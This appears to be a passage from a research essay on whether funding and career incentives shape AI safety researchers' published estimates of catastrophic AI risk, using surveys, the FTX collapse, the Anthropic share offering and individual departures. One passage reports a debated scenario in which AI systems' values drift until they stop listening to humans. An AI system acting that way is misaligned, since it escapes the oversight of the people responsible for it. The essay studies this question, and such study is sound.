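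Although large, the 2025–26 surge is not a clean test of whether funding raises risk estimates, because beliefs about AI helped to cause it. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more partly because many experts, and the head of its AI safety grantmaking, now expect transformative AI sooner. Most of the new money also comes from people who were already worried. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. If risk estimates rose during this surge, the worry could have produced the money rather than the other way round. A cleaner test needs a change in funding caused by events outside the field.

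### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund seemed to provide a test of whether estimates follow funding. It opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and quickly became one of AI safety's main donors. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces $18.7 million in named AI safety grants between February and August, and cites an estimate of about $32 million overall. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* warns that the fund may not have fulfilled all of its grants, even those made up to August. The funding stopped when FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

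FTX failed for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI was, so a fall in its grantees' risk estimates relative to those of similar people would have been good evidence for the incentive-inflation hypothesis. If their estimates had held steady, the hypothesis would have looked weaker, at least for effects that appear within a year or so.

OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing. Difference-in-differences can remove the effect of a shared event only if the event moves both groups by the same amount, and ChatGPT probably did not. Safety researchers who had followed earlier language models may have found it less surprising than other academics did. If it raised the grantees' estimates by four points and everyone else's by seven, the calculated effect would be minus three points, and a critic would attribute to the lost grants a difference that came entirely from ChatGPT.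 If the release instead alarmed the grantees more than other people, it would hide a real effect of losing the money.

It is also hard to say which researchers were unexposed to the loss of funding. The fund had announced far more than it spent on AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* cites a launch pledge of about $160 million, although the fund also supported other causes. Researchers who had never received a grant could reasonably have expected one, so they lost that prospect. Many grantees also had other donors. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, received $6.6 million from the Future Fund in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year and another $5.3 million the next. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, so for some researchers the loss may have lasted only a few months.

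FTX's collapse also hurt the reputation of effective altruism, the movement to which many safety researchers belonged. FTX's founder had been the movement's best-known donor, and his disgrace made ties to it embarrassing. Grantees might have changed their estimates because they lost income or because the movement's approval was worth less, and the comparison could not separate the two causes.

The larger problem is that nobody appears to have published risk estimates that the fund's grantees made before and after its collapse. Two big surveys had just finished (the 2022 ESPAI on 3 August and the XPT in October), but neither sorted its participants by funder. Some grantees have given estimates in interviews and essays, but they chose when to do so, and someone who has recently become more worried may be more likely to write about it.

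A researcher may still be able to recover part of the experiment by comparing people who received grants in July 2022 with people who received them in September, because many recipients had to return money the fund paid them after 11 August. Both groups had persuaded the same funder, and both saw ChatGPT. They differed mainly in whether they were likely to have to repay. Manifund has preserved the fund's list of grants in Trace, its database of AI safety funding, so finding the recipients should be fairly easy. Finding dated estimates from 2022, in old emails or private forecasting records, would be much harder. Asking people now what they believed then would be unreliable because they may remember their old views as closer to their present ones. The groups would also be small, and some of the July recipients may have feared having to repay as well.

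### What AI researchers in general have answered

The fund gave AI Impacts $250,000 towards its survey of AI researchers (ESPAI). The survey's 2022 round ended about three months before FTX collapsed, and the 2023 round took place eleven months after. Comparing the two rounds therefore gives some idea of how opinion changed over this period among people who mostly had no safety grant to lose.

Its longest-running risk question asks respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these results for the "extremely bad" outcome:

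| Round | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | 5% | | |
| 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The typical estimate has hardly changed since 2016, while AI safety funding has grown many times over. A separate team's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found a lower median of 2%, which also doesn't suggest a steady rise.

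The mean fell by five percentage points between 2022 and 2023 because fewer people gave high answers, though the median didn't change. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Even if every respondent had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread, random sampling would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 tries. The venues added in 2023 don't explain it either, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from them held similar opinions to the others. The remaining explanations are that researchers changed their minds or that the two groups of respondents differed in some less visible way.

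None of this tests the charge directly, because few of these respondents work in AI safety. Their answers can serve as the unexposed group in a difference-in-differences comparison, but they provide no information about the exposed group. If the mean estimate among a set of Future Fund grantees had stayed the same over this period, the comparison would show a relative rise of five points for the grantees.

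The respondents have a professional stake in AI going well, and investors became much keener to fund it after ChatGPT. The falling mean is still weak evidence that industry money makes researchers complacent, though a critic of AI companies could cite it as proof. The timing also fits a change in who answered, or a year of using chatbots that many people found fairly harmless. The argument linking safety grants to rising estimates is weak in the same way. The respondents had not ignored the year's news either, since their forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier.

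The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Researchers evidently became more sympathetic to the field, but the typical researcher did not raise their estimate of the worst outcome. Support for safety research is therefore a poor substitute for risk estimates when testing the effect of funding.

The wording of the question affected estimates at least as much as the passing of a year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports mean answers of 14.4%, 16.2% and 19.4% to its three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, compared with 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome.

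### How many people the test needs

A well-timed survey with consistent wording can still miss a real effect if too few people take part. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. The 2026 leaders' survey provides realistic numbers for calculating power. Its 59 respondents gave a mean risk of 34% and a median of 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their mean, was 24.2 percentage points.

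Suppose the organisers survey 59 different leaders a year later. The standard error, which is the typical gap that chance alone would produce between the two averages, is:

24.2 × √(2 ÷ 59) ≈ 4.5 points

Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The survey would meet that standard only if the true shift were at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 12.5 points. For example, the leaders' average would have to rise from 34% to nearly 47%.

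Asking the same 59 people again works much better. Someone who said 70% the first time will probably give another high number, so individual changes vary less than the answers themselves do. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is:

24.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 15.3 points

Dividing by the square root of 59 gives a standard error of 2.0 points, and the smallest shift the survey could reliably detect falls to about 5.6 points. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. If it were 0.5, the smallest detectable shift would be almost 9 points.

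These figures are for one group, but difference-in-differences also needs an unexposed group, which adds random variation. With 59 people in each group, equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8 between the same person's answers in the two rounds, the smallest detectable effect is about 8 points. If each round surveyed new people, it would be nearly 18 points.

One prediction suggested earlier is that doubling grants would raise the odds recipients give to catastrophe by half. Someone at the leaders' median would move from 25% to 33%. A comparison of two separate samples of 59 people would miss that 8-point shift more often than not. Surveying the same people before and after, in two panels of 59, one with the extra grants and one without, would detect it about four times in five. Detecting a three-point effect as reliably would take around 400 people in each group, more than LEAP's entire expert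 panel.

The required sample is probably larger, because some people will drop out and colleagues who share a funder and an office are likely to influence each other. Ten people at one organisation therefore provide less information than ten at separate ones. A small survey that found no change would not show that funding has no effect on safety researchers' estimates, since it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

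### The Anthropic share offering

A much larger funding shock may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is about 60 times the estimated amount AI safety donors will give in 2026, based on Manifund's table. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees are now rich enough to make large gifts.

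No one knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders can withdraw their pledge. The company will match employees' donations by up to three to one, but the value of all this giving depends on the share price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each co-founder was worth $3.7 billion, which would have made their combined 80% pledge worth about $21 billion. The value of that pledge rose more than fivefold over the next ten months, with no change in the percentage promised.

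The offering affects two groups that may have opposite incentives. Safety researchers who hope for grants gain if donors think the danger is serious. Anthropic's employees hold shares that could lose much of their value if governments decided that the technology was too dangerous to sell. The company seems aware of this, since it has reportedly been asking job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fortune, 2026). If the earlier prediction about such groups is right, their risk estimates should diverge as the money arrives.

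Grant-seekers, though, may benefit more from a moderate estimate than from the highest one. The new donors will be people who chose to build advanced AI at Anthropic, which describes the technology as dangerous. They may prefer researchers who think the risk is serious but manageable by a careful developer. An applicant who put the risk at 2% would then have a reason to raise that estimate, and one who put it at 90% and wanted Anthropic to close would have a reason to lower it. The spread of estimates would shrink, possibly without any change in the average. Anyone testing for this effect should therefore record individual answers and predict changes in the spread as well as in the average.

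Some people in the field can serve as a comparison group. The Astralis Foundation, which expected to provide about $100 million in 2026, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Staff at government safety institutes draw public salaries. People funded by either source could still change jobs, but their pay should depend less on Anthropic's share price than the pay of researchers whom Anthropic employees fund directly.

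The date of the offering is a poor dividing line between before and after, because people had been expecting the money for months. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. The launch post *We're building grantmaking.ai* said that AI safety was about to receive billions. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. Researchers who read such posts may have adjusted their careers, and perhaps their views, before the offering. Even the leaders' survey, with data from February 2026, came after the founders announced their pledge.

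Later movements in the share price may offer a better test. When Anthropic's shares fall because borrowing has become more expensive, planned donations shrink but little is learned about AI risk, whereas a fall caused by a disappointing new model is also evidence about how fast AI is advancing. Pollard lists high borrowing costs among the reasons for the sector's recent volatility. Researchers could survey a panel every few months and compare its risk estimates after several such falls, which would be far more informative than a comparison around a single date. They would need someone to classify the cause of each price movement without seeing the survey results.

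Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, which leaves a few months to collect a baseline. The survey would have to ask the same people for a risk estimate each time, in the same words and for the same period. It should be anonymous to outsiders but link each person's answers with a code, and it should keep following people who change jobs. It would also need facts that earlier surveys did not collect: what share of each person's income comes from which funder, when that funding ends, how much they expect to receive from AI company donors, and roughly how much AI company stock they own. Two rounds before the spring would show whether the groups' estimates were already diverging. The researchers should also publish their predictions for each group before employees can sell the shares.

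## Do estimates fall when people leave the field?

If rewards keep a person's risk estimate high, the estimate should fall after they leave the field and the rewards stop. A change in funding reaches many people in the same month, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the month's AI news. People leave their jobs at different times, so no single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, can explain what happens to the estimates of everyone who leaves.

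### The ideal test

A researcher would ask several hundred people in the field for a confidential risk estimate every six months, using the same wording and starting before any of them had thought of leaving. When someone left, the researcher would compare them with colleagues who stayed and had similar jobs and earlier estimates. The difference-in-differences calculation is the same as for a funding change, except that before and after are measured from each leaver's exit date.

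The result depends heavily on when the "before" estimate is taken. Suppose that Ana, the invented researcher from earlier sections, leaves her non-profit to write software for hospitals. Eighteen months before her last day, she put the risk at 30%. She said 22% six months before leaving, 15% in her last week, and 14% a year later. Her colleagues who stayed said 30% throughout. Ana's estimate fell by 16 points in total, but only one point of that came after her last week. Because the other 15 came while the non-profit was still paying her, she probably left because she had become less worried. A researcher who had only her first and last answers could easily have concluded that her estimate fell because she no longer depended on the salary.

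An employee's last day is an imprecise dividing line, because the incentive can weaken months earlier, once she has privately decided to leave and no longer needs her boss's approval. The survey should therefore ask people whether they are thinking of leaving.

Random variation in the answers can also hide a real fall. People are more likely to quit safety work when they feel unusually unworried, so their next estimate will tend to rise back toward their usual one. Averaging several estimates from before they leave reduces this problem.

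### What the charge predicts

Someone who leaves AI safety for unrelated work gives up the salary and perhaps, in time, the audience. If those incentives had raised their risk estimate, it should fall after they leave. It should fall quickly if they were overstating what they believed, and more slowly if they had come to believe the higher estimate, in which case the estimate they give confidentially should fall too.

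Estimates should fall further when someone moves from a safety non-profit to an AI company, because that person loses a reward for high estimates and gains shares that could lose value if governments or customers became alarmed about AI. The prediction is weaker for people who join the company's own safety team, since that team exists only because the company thinks AI poses risks.

People who leave an AI company give up pay that rewards low estimates, so their estimates should rise, though the rise should be smaller or later for those who keep their shares. A critic who expects salaries to push estimates up at non-profits should also predict this rise, because the mechanism is the same. But a critic who believes, as Andrew Ng does, that companies profit from alarm has to predict a fall.

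If people follow the evidence, the estimates of those who leave the field should keep moving in step with those of similar people who stay. AI companies are an important exception because their employees see models and test results that outsiders don't, so joining or leaving one changes a person's evidence as well as their rewards.

### When the change comes

Timing helps to separate these explanations, provided the researcher has both public and confidential answers.

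| When the leaver's estimate moves away from the stayers' | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Before the person decides to leave | They changed their mind, which may be why they left |
| At the exit, in public but not in confidential answers | The job had affected what they said |
| Gradually after the exit, in both | The job's rewards had affected what they believed, or their new surroundings do now |
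| Never | The job had little effect, or its rewards outlasted it |

Rewards often outlast a job. Ana's closest friends may still work in AI safety, and her old essays are still online under her name. In a sceptical essay on AI risk, one forecaster noted that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field lives, often raise their estimates, and took this as a sign of social pressure. Someone who found the case for high risk convincing replied that the rest of society pushes the other way, and that having peers to discuss such a strange idea with had made it easier to weigh. Researchers could test whether friends matter more than salaries by comparing people who leave their job but stay in the area with people who move away but keep their job. If friends matter more, the second group's estimates should change more.

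A person's finances can also change while their friends and job stay the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic people in the field, has written that he received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. He has remained very pessimistic. This is some evidence that he isn't giving high risk estimates to protect his salary, but his reputation is still built on them.

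People who leave the field also tend to stop publishing estimates. Someone who has left to program for a hospital has little reason to announce a p(doom), and former employees of AI companies may have signed agreements not to criticise those companies. The leavers who still speak publicly are therefore probably more alarmed, on average, than leavers in general.

### People who left AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023. In a tweet quoted in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*, he explained that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He also said Google had acted very responsibly.

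Hinton's views had begun to change before he left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that in a CBS interview that March, he said he had until quite recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say, according to KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*. Soon after leaving, he was speaking freely of "the existential threat", MIT Sloan reported. Most likely, Hinton became more worried, then left, and then said more of what he already thought. A survey that recorded only his public statements would show his concern rising sharply when he left, and a critic could wrongly conclude that Google's money had led him to believe the risk was lower.

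Hinton's later estimates vary too much to show whether leaving affected them. He first gave about 10% in 2023, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report. On video in 2024, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50% but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He said 10 to 20% took everyone's opinion into account. That December he raised his earlier public figure of 10% because AI was developing much faster than he had expected, according to Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years* (2024).

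In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and that it would be silly to say 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). By mid-October he was back to 10 to 20%, and said he was only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not making a prediction. Six days later, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%.

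A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so Hinton's stated odds varied about a hundredfold after he left Google, with no further change of employer to explain it. He may have been answering different questions, or a headline may have dropped a qualification. When a person's statements vary this much, comparing one from before an exit with one from after it is nearly useless for measuring the effect of leaving. The 2024 remark also suggests that leaving a company doesn't close the gap between private and public estimates, since Hinton was still lowering his number out of deference to other people's views.

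Daniel Kokotajlo's case is more useful because he gave a number while he was still at OpenAI. He joined in 2022 to work on forecasting, and later worked mostly on tests for dangerous capabilities. During that time, he wrote in an online discussion that his p(doom) was "something like 80%". He left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing. Timewell, citing reporting by Vox, puts the amount at about 85% of his family's net worth. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, and in an interview publicised by Sobat he put the chance of extinction at 70%.

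If estimates follow incentives, Kokotajlo's should have risen, because he left a company that gains from reassurance and started running an organisation whose work matters more if the danger is great. His estimate instead stayed about the same or fell slightly, though the two figures may not refer to exactly the same outcome. His incentives may also have changed less than they appear to have. OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May 2024 and said that it would not take equity from people who hadn't signed, so he may still have the shares. Even so, he put the risk at about 80% while OpenAI was paying him, and was willing to lose most of his wealth to speak freely. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't rule out motivated belief.

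He said he left because he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly. Losing trust gradually would normally raise someone's risk estimate before they leave rather than after. He has published too few estimates to show whether his rose before he left.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He doesn't seem to have published a risk estimate before he left, so we can't tell whether his estimate changed. The replies from people who stayed are more informative. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another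 Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Hubinger and Marks said this shortly before a share offering that stood to make many employees rich. So at least some people at Anthropic can say alarming things without leaving, and someone who says them after leaving may not have changed their mind.

### People who became less worried

The best-known move in the other direction came in 2025, when Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the forecasting group Epoch AI to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems and aims to automate the whole economy. A participant in a forum discussion of their views pointed out that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. If estimates follow incentives, his risk estimate should fall.

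Barnett replied that he had developed his core views before he could profit much from them. He pointed to hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023 expressing scepticism about AI risk, and said he had no plan to start an AI company until shortly before he did. The surviving record supports his main claim. In 2023 he put the chance of AIs suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone in the single digits, which is low for someone in his circle. Another participant objected that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, so a person might give up a lot to keep a consistent story. That is true, but it can't explain why he was sceptical before the company existed.

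It is harder to tell whether Barnett's views moved further once he had a company. A critic compared a 2023 comment of his with a 2025 article by the company's founders. In the comment, Barnett described people gradually handing over their work and then their power to AI systems, whose values drift until they stop listening to humans. He called this "somewhat likely" and very bad. The critic argued that by 2025 he was treating much the same future as inevitable and good. Barnett agreed that his views had changed, but said the critic was exaggerating. He said he should have distinguished between AIs seizing power violently, which he still considers bad and unlikely, and people handing it over voluntarily, which he thinks would probably be good or at least neutral.

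Barnett's later views don imply that AIs are less likely to end up in charge in the same story. His view of how bad that would be has changed, or become clearer. If he were surveyed on the probability of a "catastrophe", his answer would be lower whether he had come to think that outcome less likely or less bad. The wording can also make his estimates look lower than they are. In another forum comment, Barnett put the chance that all intelligent life will go extinct this century at around 1%, but he counted AIs as intelligent life, so that figure excludes futures in which they replace humanity. His co-founders have mostly published forecasts of when AI will transform the economy, which provide little information about risk.

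A co-founder of Epoch who stayed there has also become less worried. He has written that he helped start the group to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and that he grew more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. A difference-in-differences analysis would subtract his change from the changes among colleagues who left, which might leave little of their scepticism to attribute to Mechanize. Epoch has taken money from both OpenAI and effective altruist donors, so he has incentives to give both lower and higher estimates of the risks.

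None of these people left for work unrelated to AI, the kind of departure most relevant to the original charge. Some people have certainly left AI safety and come to doubt it, but nobody appears to have published a well-documented case with dated risk estimates from before and after they left.

### What it would take

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. Kokotajlo's shows that owning company shares doesn't always keep a person's risk estimate low, and Barnett's shows that a person can be sceptical before having an AI company to protect. But so few cases can't show the average effect of leaving. If leaving had no effect and estimates were equally likely to rise or fall, three out of three cases would still fit the charge one time in eight. That calculation also assumes that whoever chose the cases didn't know the results, but the exits of Hinton and Kokotajlo drew attention partly because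 both men raised the alarm.

There seems to be no systematic dataset of risk estimates from people who have left the field. In an online discussion of career incentives, one participant asked what proportion of safety researchers who join AI companies later switch to making the systems more capable, but nobody gave figures. Departures from OpenAI could have provided a good sample, with the colleagues who stayed as a natural comparison group. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that, by August 2024, nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Reconstructing what both groups believed before the departures would now depend on old messages and posts, which would overrepresent the people who wrote most about risk.

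By the earlier power calculation, a study needs about 60 leavers and 60 matched stayers to detect an eight-point effect reliably. Estimates should move in opposite directions for people who leave safety work and people who leave AI companies, so each group needs its own 60 leavers. If one person in ten leaves each year, a survey that starts with 300 safety workers and 300 company employees would collect roughly that many exits in two years. It would need more safety workers if many of them moved to AI companies instead of leaving the field altogether. The study would take four years, because it would also need a year of answers before and after those two years. LEAP already surveys the same experts repeatedly, but at that rate its 195 members from the AI industry and AI policy would supply only about 20 exits of all kinds a year.

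The questionnaire can be short. It should ask how likely a precisely described outcome is and, separately, how bad it would be. Separating those two questions would have settled much of the argument about Barnett. It should also ask what number people would give in public, whether they are thinking of leaving, and whether any agreement limits what they can say. After someone leaves, the researchers would need to know who pays them now, which shares they kept, and how many of their close friends still work in the field. Answers given after people leave are worth paying more for, because they are the hardest to get.

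## Do funded and unfunded people with similar views give different numbers?

Few people have published a risk estimate both before and after leaving a job, but thousands with different employers have given at least one. If money raises estimates, people whose pay depends on the danger being real should give higher estimates than similar people whose pay doesn't. Researchers in medicine and economics have made many such comparisons.

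### Funding effects in other fields

Companies pay for many studies of their own drugs and medical devices, while governments and charities pay for others. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing the two groups. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the rest to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as low quality.

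Company-sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), so careless methods don't explain the gap. But a sponsor can follow all the rules and still choose a question likely to give the answer it wants, for instance by testing its drug against a weak competitor. AI companies and safety researchers have similar freedom when they decide which behaviours to test a model for.

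Sponsorship also seems to affect how people describe what they found. In company-sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results 0.83 times as often as in other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, measured larger benefits when they had no company funding. Yet 18 of the 19 company-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28. Researchers could run a similar check on AI risk by asking readers who don't know the funder whether a paper's summary claims more than its results support.

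The share of funding that comes from industry may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those industry funded jointly with others.

The gap was far wider in research on passive smoking. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who later worked on the Cochrane review, collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Passive smoking was found harmless in 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, against 13% of the others, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. The report's figure of "88 times more likely" is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of probabilities is about seven. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding, so readers usually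 couldn't have discovered the pattern from the articles alone. The gap is hard to explain by differences in evidence, because the reviews all summarized much the same published science.

An example from economics is closer to AI risk because it concerns salaried researchers rather than commercial sponsors. In quantitative easing, a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, compared central-bank researchers' papers on its effects with those by academics. The central-bank papers reported larger effects on output and inflation, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek later showed that some of these differences are no longer statistically significant if extreme estimates are given less weight. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied that most of the extreme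 estimates come from influential papers in respectable journals, and that they saw no reason to discount them.

"Fifty Shades of QE" found that central-bank researchers who reported larger effects of quantitative easing on output went on to have better careers. This is direct evidence of a career incentive in central banking, whereas critics of AI safety usually assume that such an incentive exists in that field. Their assumption could be tested by checking whether safety researchers who publish high risk estimates later win more grants or promotions than equally productive colleagues who publish low ones. If they don't, the claim that incentives drive high estimates would be weaker, regardless of how the average estimates of funded and unfunded people compare.

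Medicine is well suited to these comparisons. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most trial reports declare their funding and trials within one area are often similar enough to combine. The papers in the Cochrane review covered more than 8,000 trials. If half of independent trials favour the drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of company trials do, and detecting that difference reliably takes about 210 trials of each kind.

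Estimates of AI risk all concern a single future, whereas drug research covers thousands of drugs. The people who make these estimates also define catastrophe differently, influence one another, and rarely say who pays them when they give a number.

Even in medicine and economics, a gap between funded and unfunded people doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could look for authors who already doubted the harm, and central banks may hire economists who already believe in their policies. To measure how money affects views, researchers need to know what people thought before they were paid.

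### Matching people on what they thought before

Matching pairs each funded person with an unfunded person who is as similar as possible in every relevant way except the source of their income. For AI risk, researchers would match people on training, familiarity with the arguments on both sides, and the estimates they gave before they first took or applied for a job in the field. They would then ask both members of each pair the same question and average the differences between their answers.

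Matching people on their current views instead can remove the effect the researchers are looking for. Suppose Ana put the risk at 10% before she joined her non-profit and says 30% now. Carla, a mathematics teacher, also said 10% back then and now says 15%. Dev, a nurse, has always said 30%. Ana's estimate is now 15 points higher than Carla's, and some of that difference may be due to Ana's job. Comparing Ana with Dev, or with anyone else matched on current estimates, would show no difference, however much the job had changed her mind. Matching on a closely related view, such as whether AI risk is a top priority, would also hide part of the effect.

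Matching people on a single earlier answer can create the opposite error. Suppose students who will later enter AI safety typically put the risk at 30%, other students typically put it at 5%, and everyone's answers vary from month to month. If a student from each group says 15% in the same survey, the first is probably less worried than usual and the second more worried. By the next survey their answers will probably have moved apart again, even if neither student has been paid anything, and an analyst could wrongly attribute the new gap to money. Averaging several early answers helps with this, as it does with people who leave the field.

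Familiarity with the arguments raises the same difficulty as attendance at effective altruism meetups, because the job can cause both. If Ana's paid reading taught her something true, researchers should hold familiarity constant. But if her colleagues mostly recommended alarming papers, the reading is one way the job influenced her. Researchers would do best to report the difference both with and without adjusting for familiarity, because they can't calculate which description is right.

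Funders may already know of a good comparison group, because many of them score applications and fund those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should have similar training and views. A funder could ask both groups for a confidential risk estimate when they apply and again a year after the decision. If the successful applicants' estimates rose more, selection would be an unlikely explanation, because everyone in the study had wanted to join the field. Some unsuccessful applicants would find money elsewhere, which would make any effect look smaller than it is. The successful ones would also learn more about AI at work, so the comparison would not separate the effect of incentives from that of evidence.

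### The nearest existing comparisons

No one appears to have published a matched comparison of this kind for AI risk. Existing surveys compare groups that differ in their incentives but also in many other ways. The highest estimates come from a survey of 89 audience members at a public talk at Harvard University, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The XPT figures in the table come from Grace and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

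| Group | What the question covered | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters (88) | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (0.10–0.75%) |
| XPT nuclear and biological risk experts | Same | 2% (1.00–4.03%) |
| XPT AI experts | Same | 3% (0.49–10.00%) |
| XPT general existential risk experts (15) | Same | 4.75% (1.9–14.0%) |
| ESPAI 2023, had thought little about the subject | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
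| ESPAI 2023, had thought a lot about it | Same | 9% |
| ESPAI 2023, academia and industry | Same | 5% each |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 (59) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk (89) | Extinction or disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Between 40% and 60% |

The odds rise more than 150-fold from top to bottom. Some of that is due to wording, because the XPT asked only about extinction, while the other surveys also included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. One of the leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. This person might look moderate in the XPT and alarmist in the leaders' survey.

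Everyone in the XPT was asked the same question, so its groups are the easiest to compare. Experts on nuclear and biological risk have little to gain professionally from AI being dangerous, yet their median estimate was about five times the superforecasters', and the two intervals don't overlap. People evidently don't need a career in AI to give higher estimates than superforecasters do. These experts may share something else with the AI experts, such as friends in effective altruism or a habit of thinking about disasters.

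The AI experts gave odds about 1.5 times those given by the nuclear and biological experts. But the AI experts' interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%, so these data are compatible with no effect, a much larger effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. The general existential risk experts probably depend most on the donors who also fund AI safety, and they gave the highest median. But there were only 15 of them, and their interval overlaps those of both other groups.

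### Who said 5%

ESPAI's subgroups are much larger. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Very few of them can be working in AI safety, so the field's salaries and grants can't explain their answers. This is good evidence that people without a financial stake also think the risk is more than negligible.

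Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, which is nearly twice the odds. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that thinking about it may have made them more worried, or that worried people may think about it more. Some of these respondents may also have been paid to think about AI risk, but the survey didn't record that.

One of the survey's more dramatic results should be read with caution. In one table in the paper, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In another, the median answer to that question among those who had thought more was 5%. If the two tables use the same groups, they can't both be right, because a median of 5% means at least half the group answered 5% or less.

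Comparing industry with academia tests whether an incentive to give low risk estimates affects the estimates people give. The median risk estimate was 5% in both groups, but industry respondents gave "extremely good" outcomes a slightly higher median probability, 12.75% against 10% in academia. That small difference is in the direction you would expect from their incentives.

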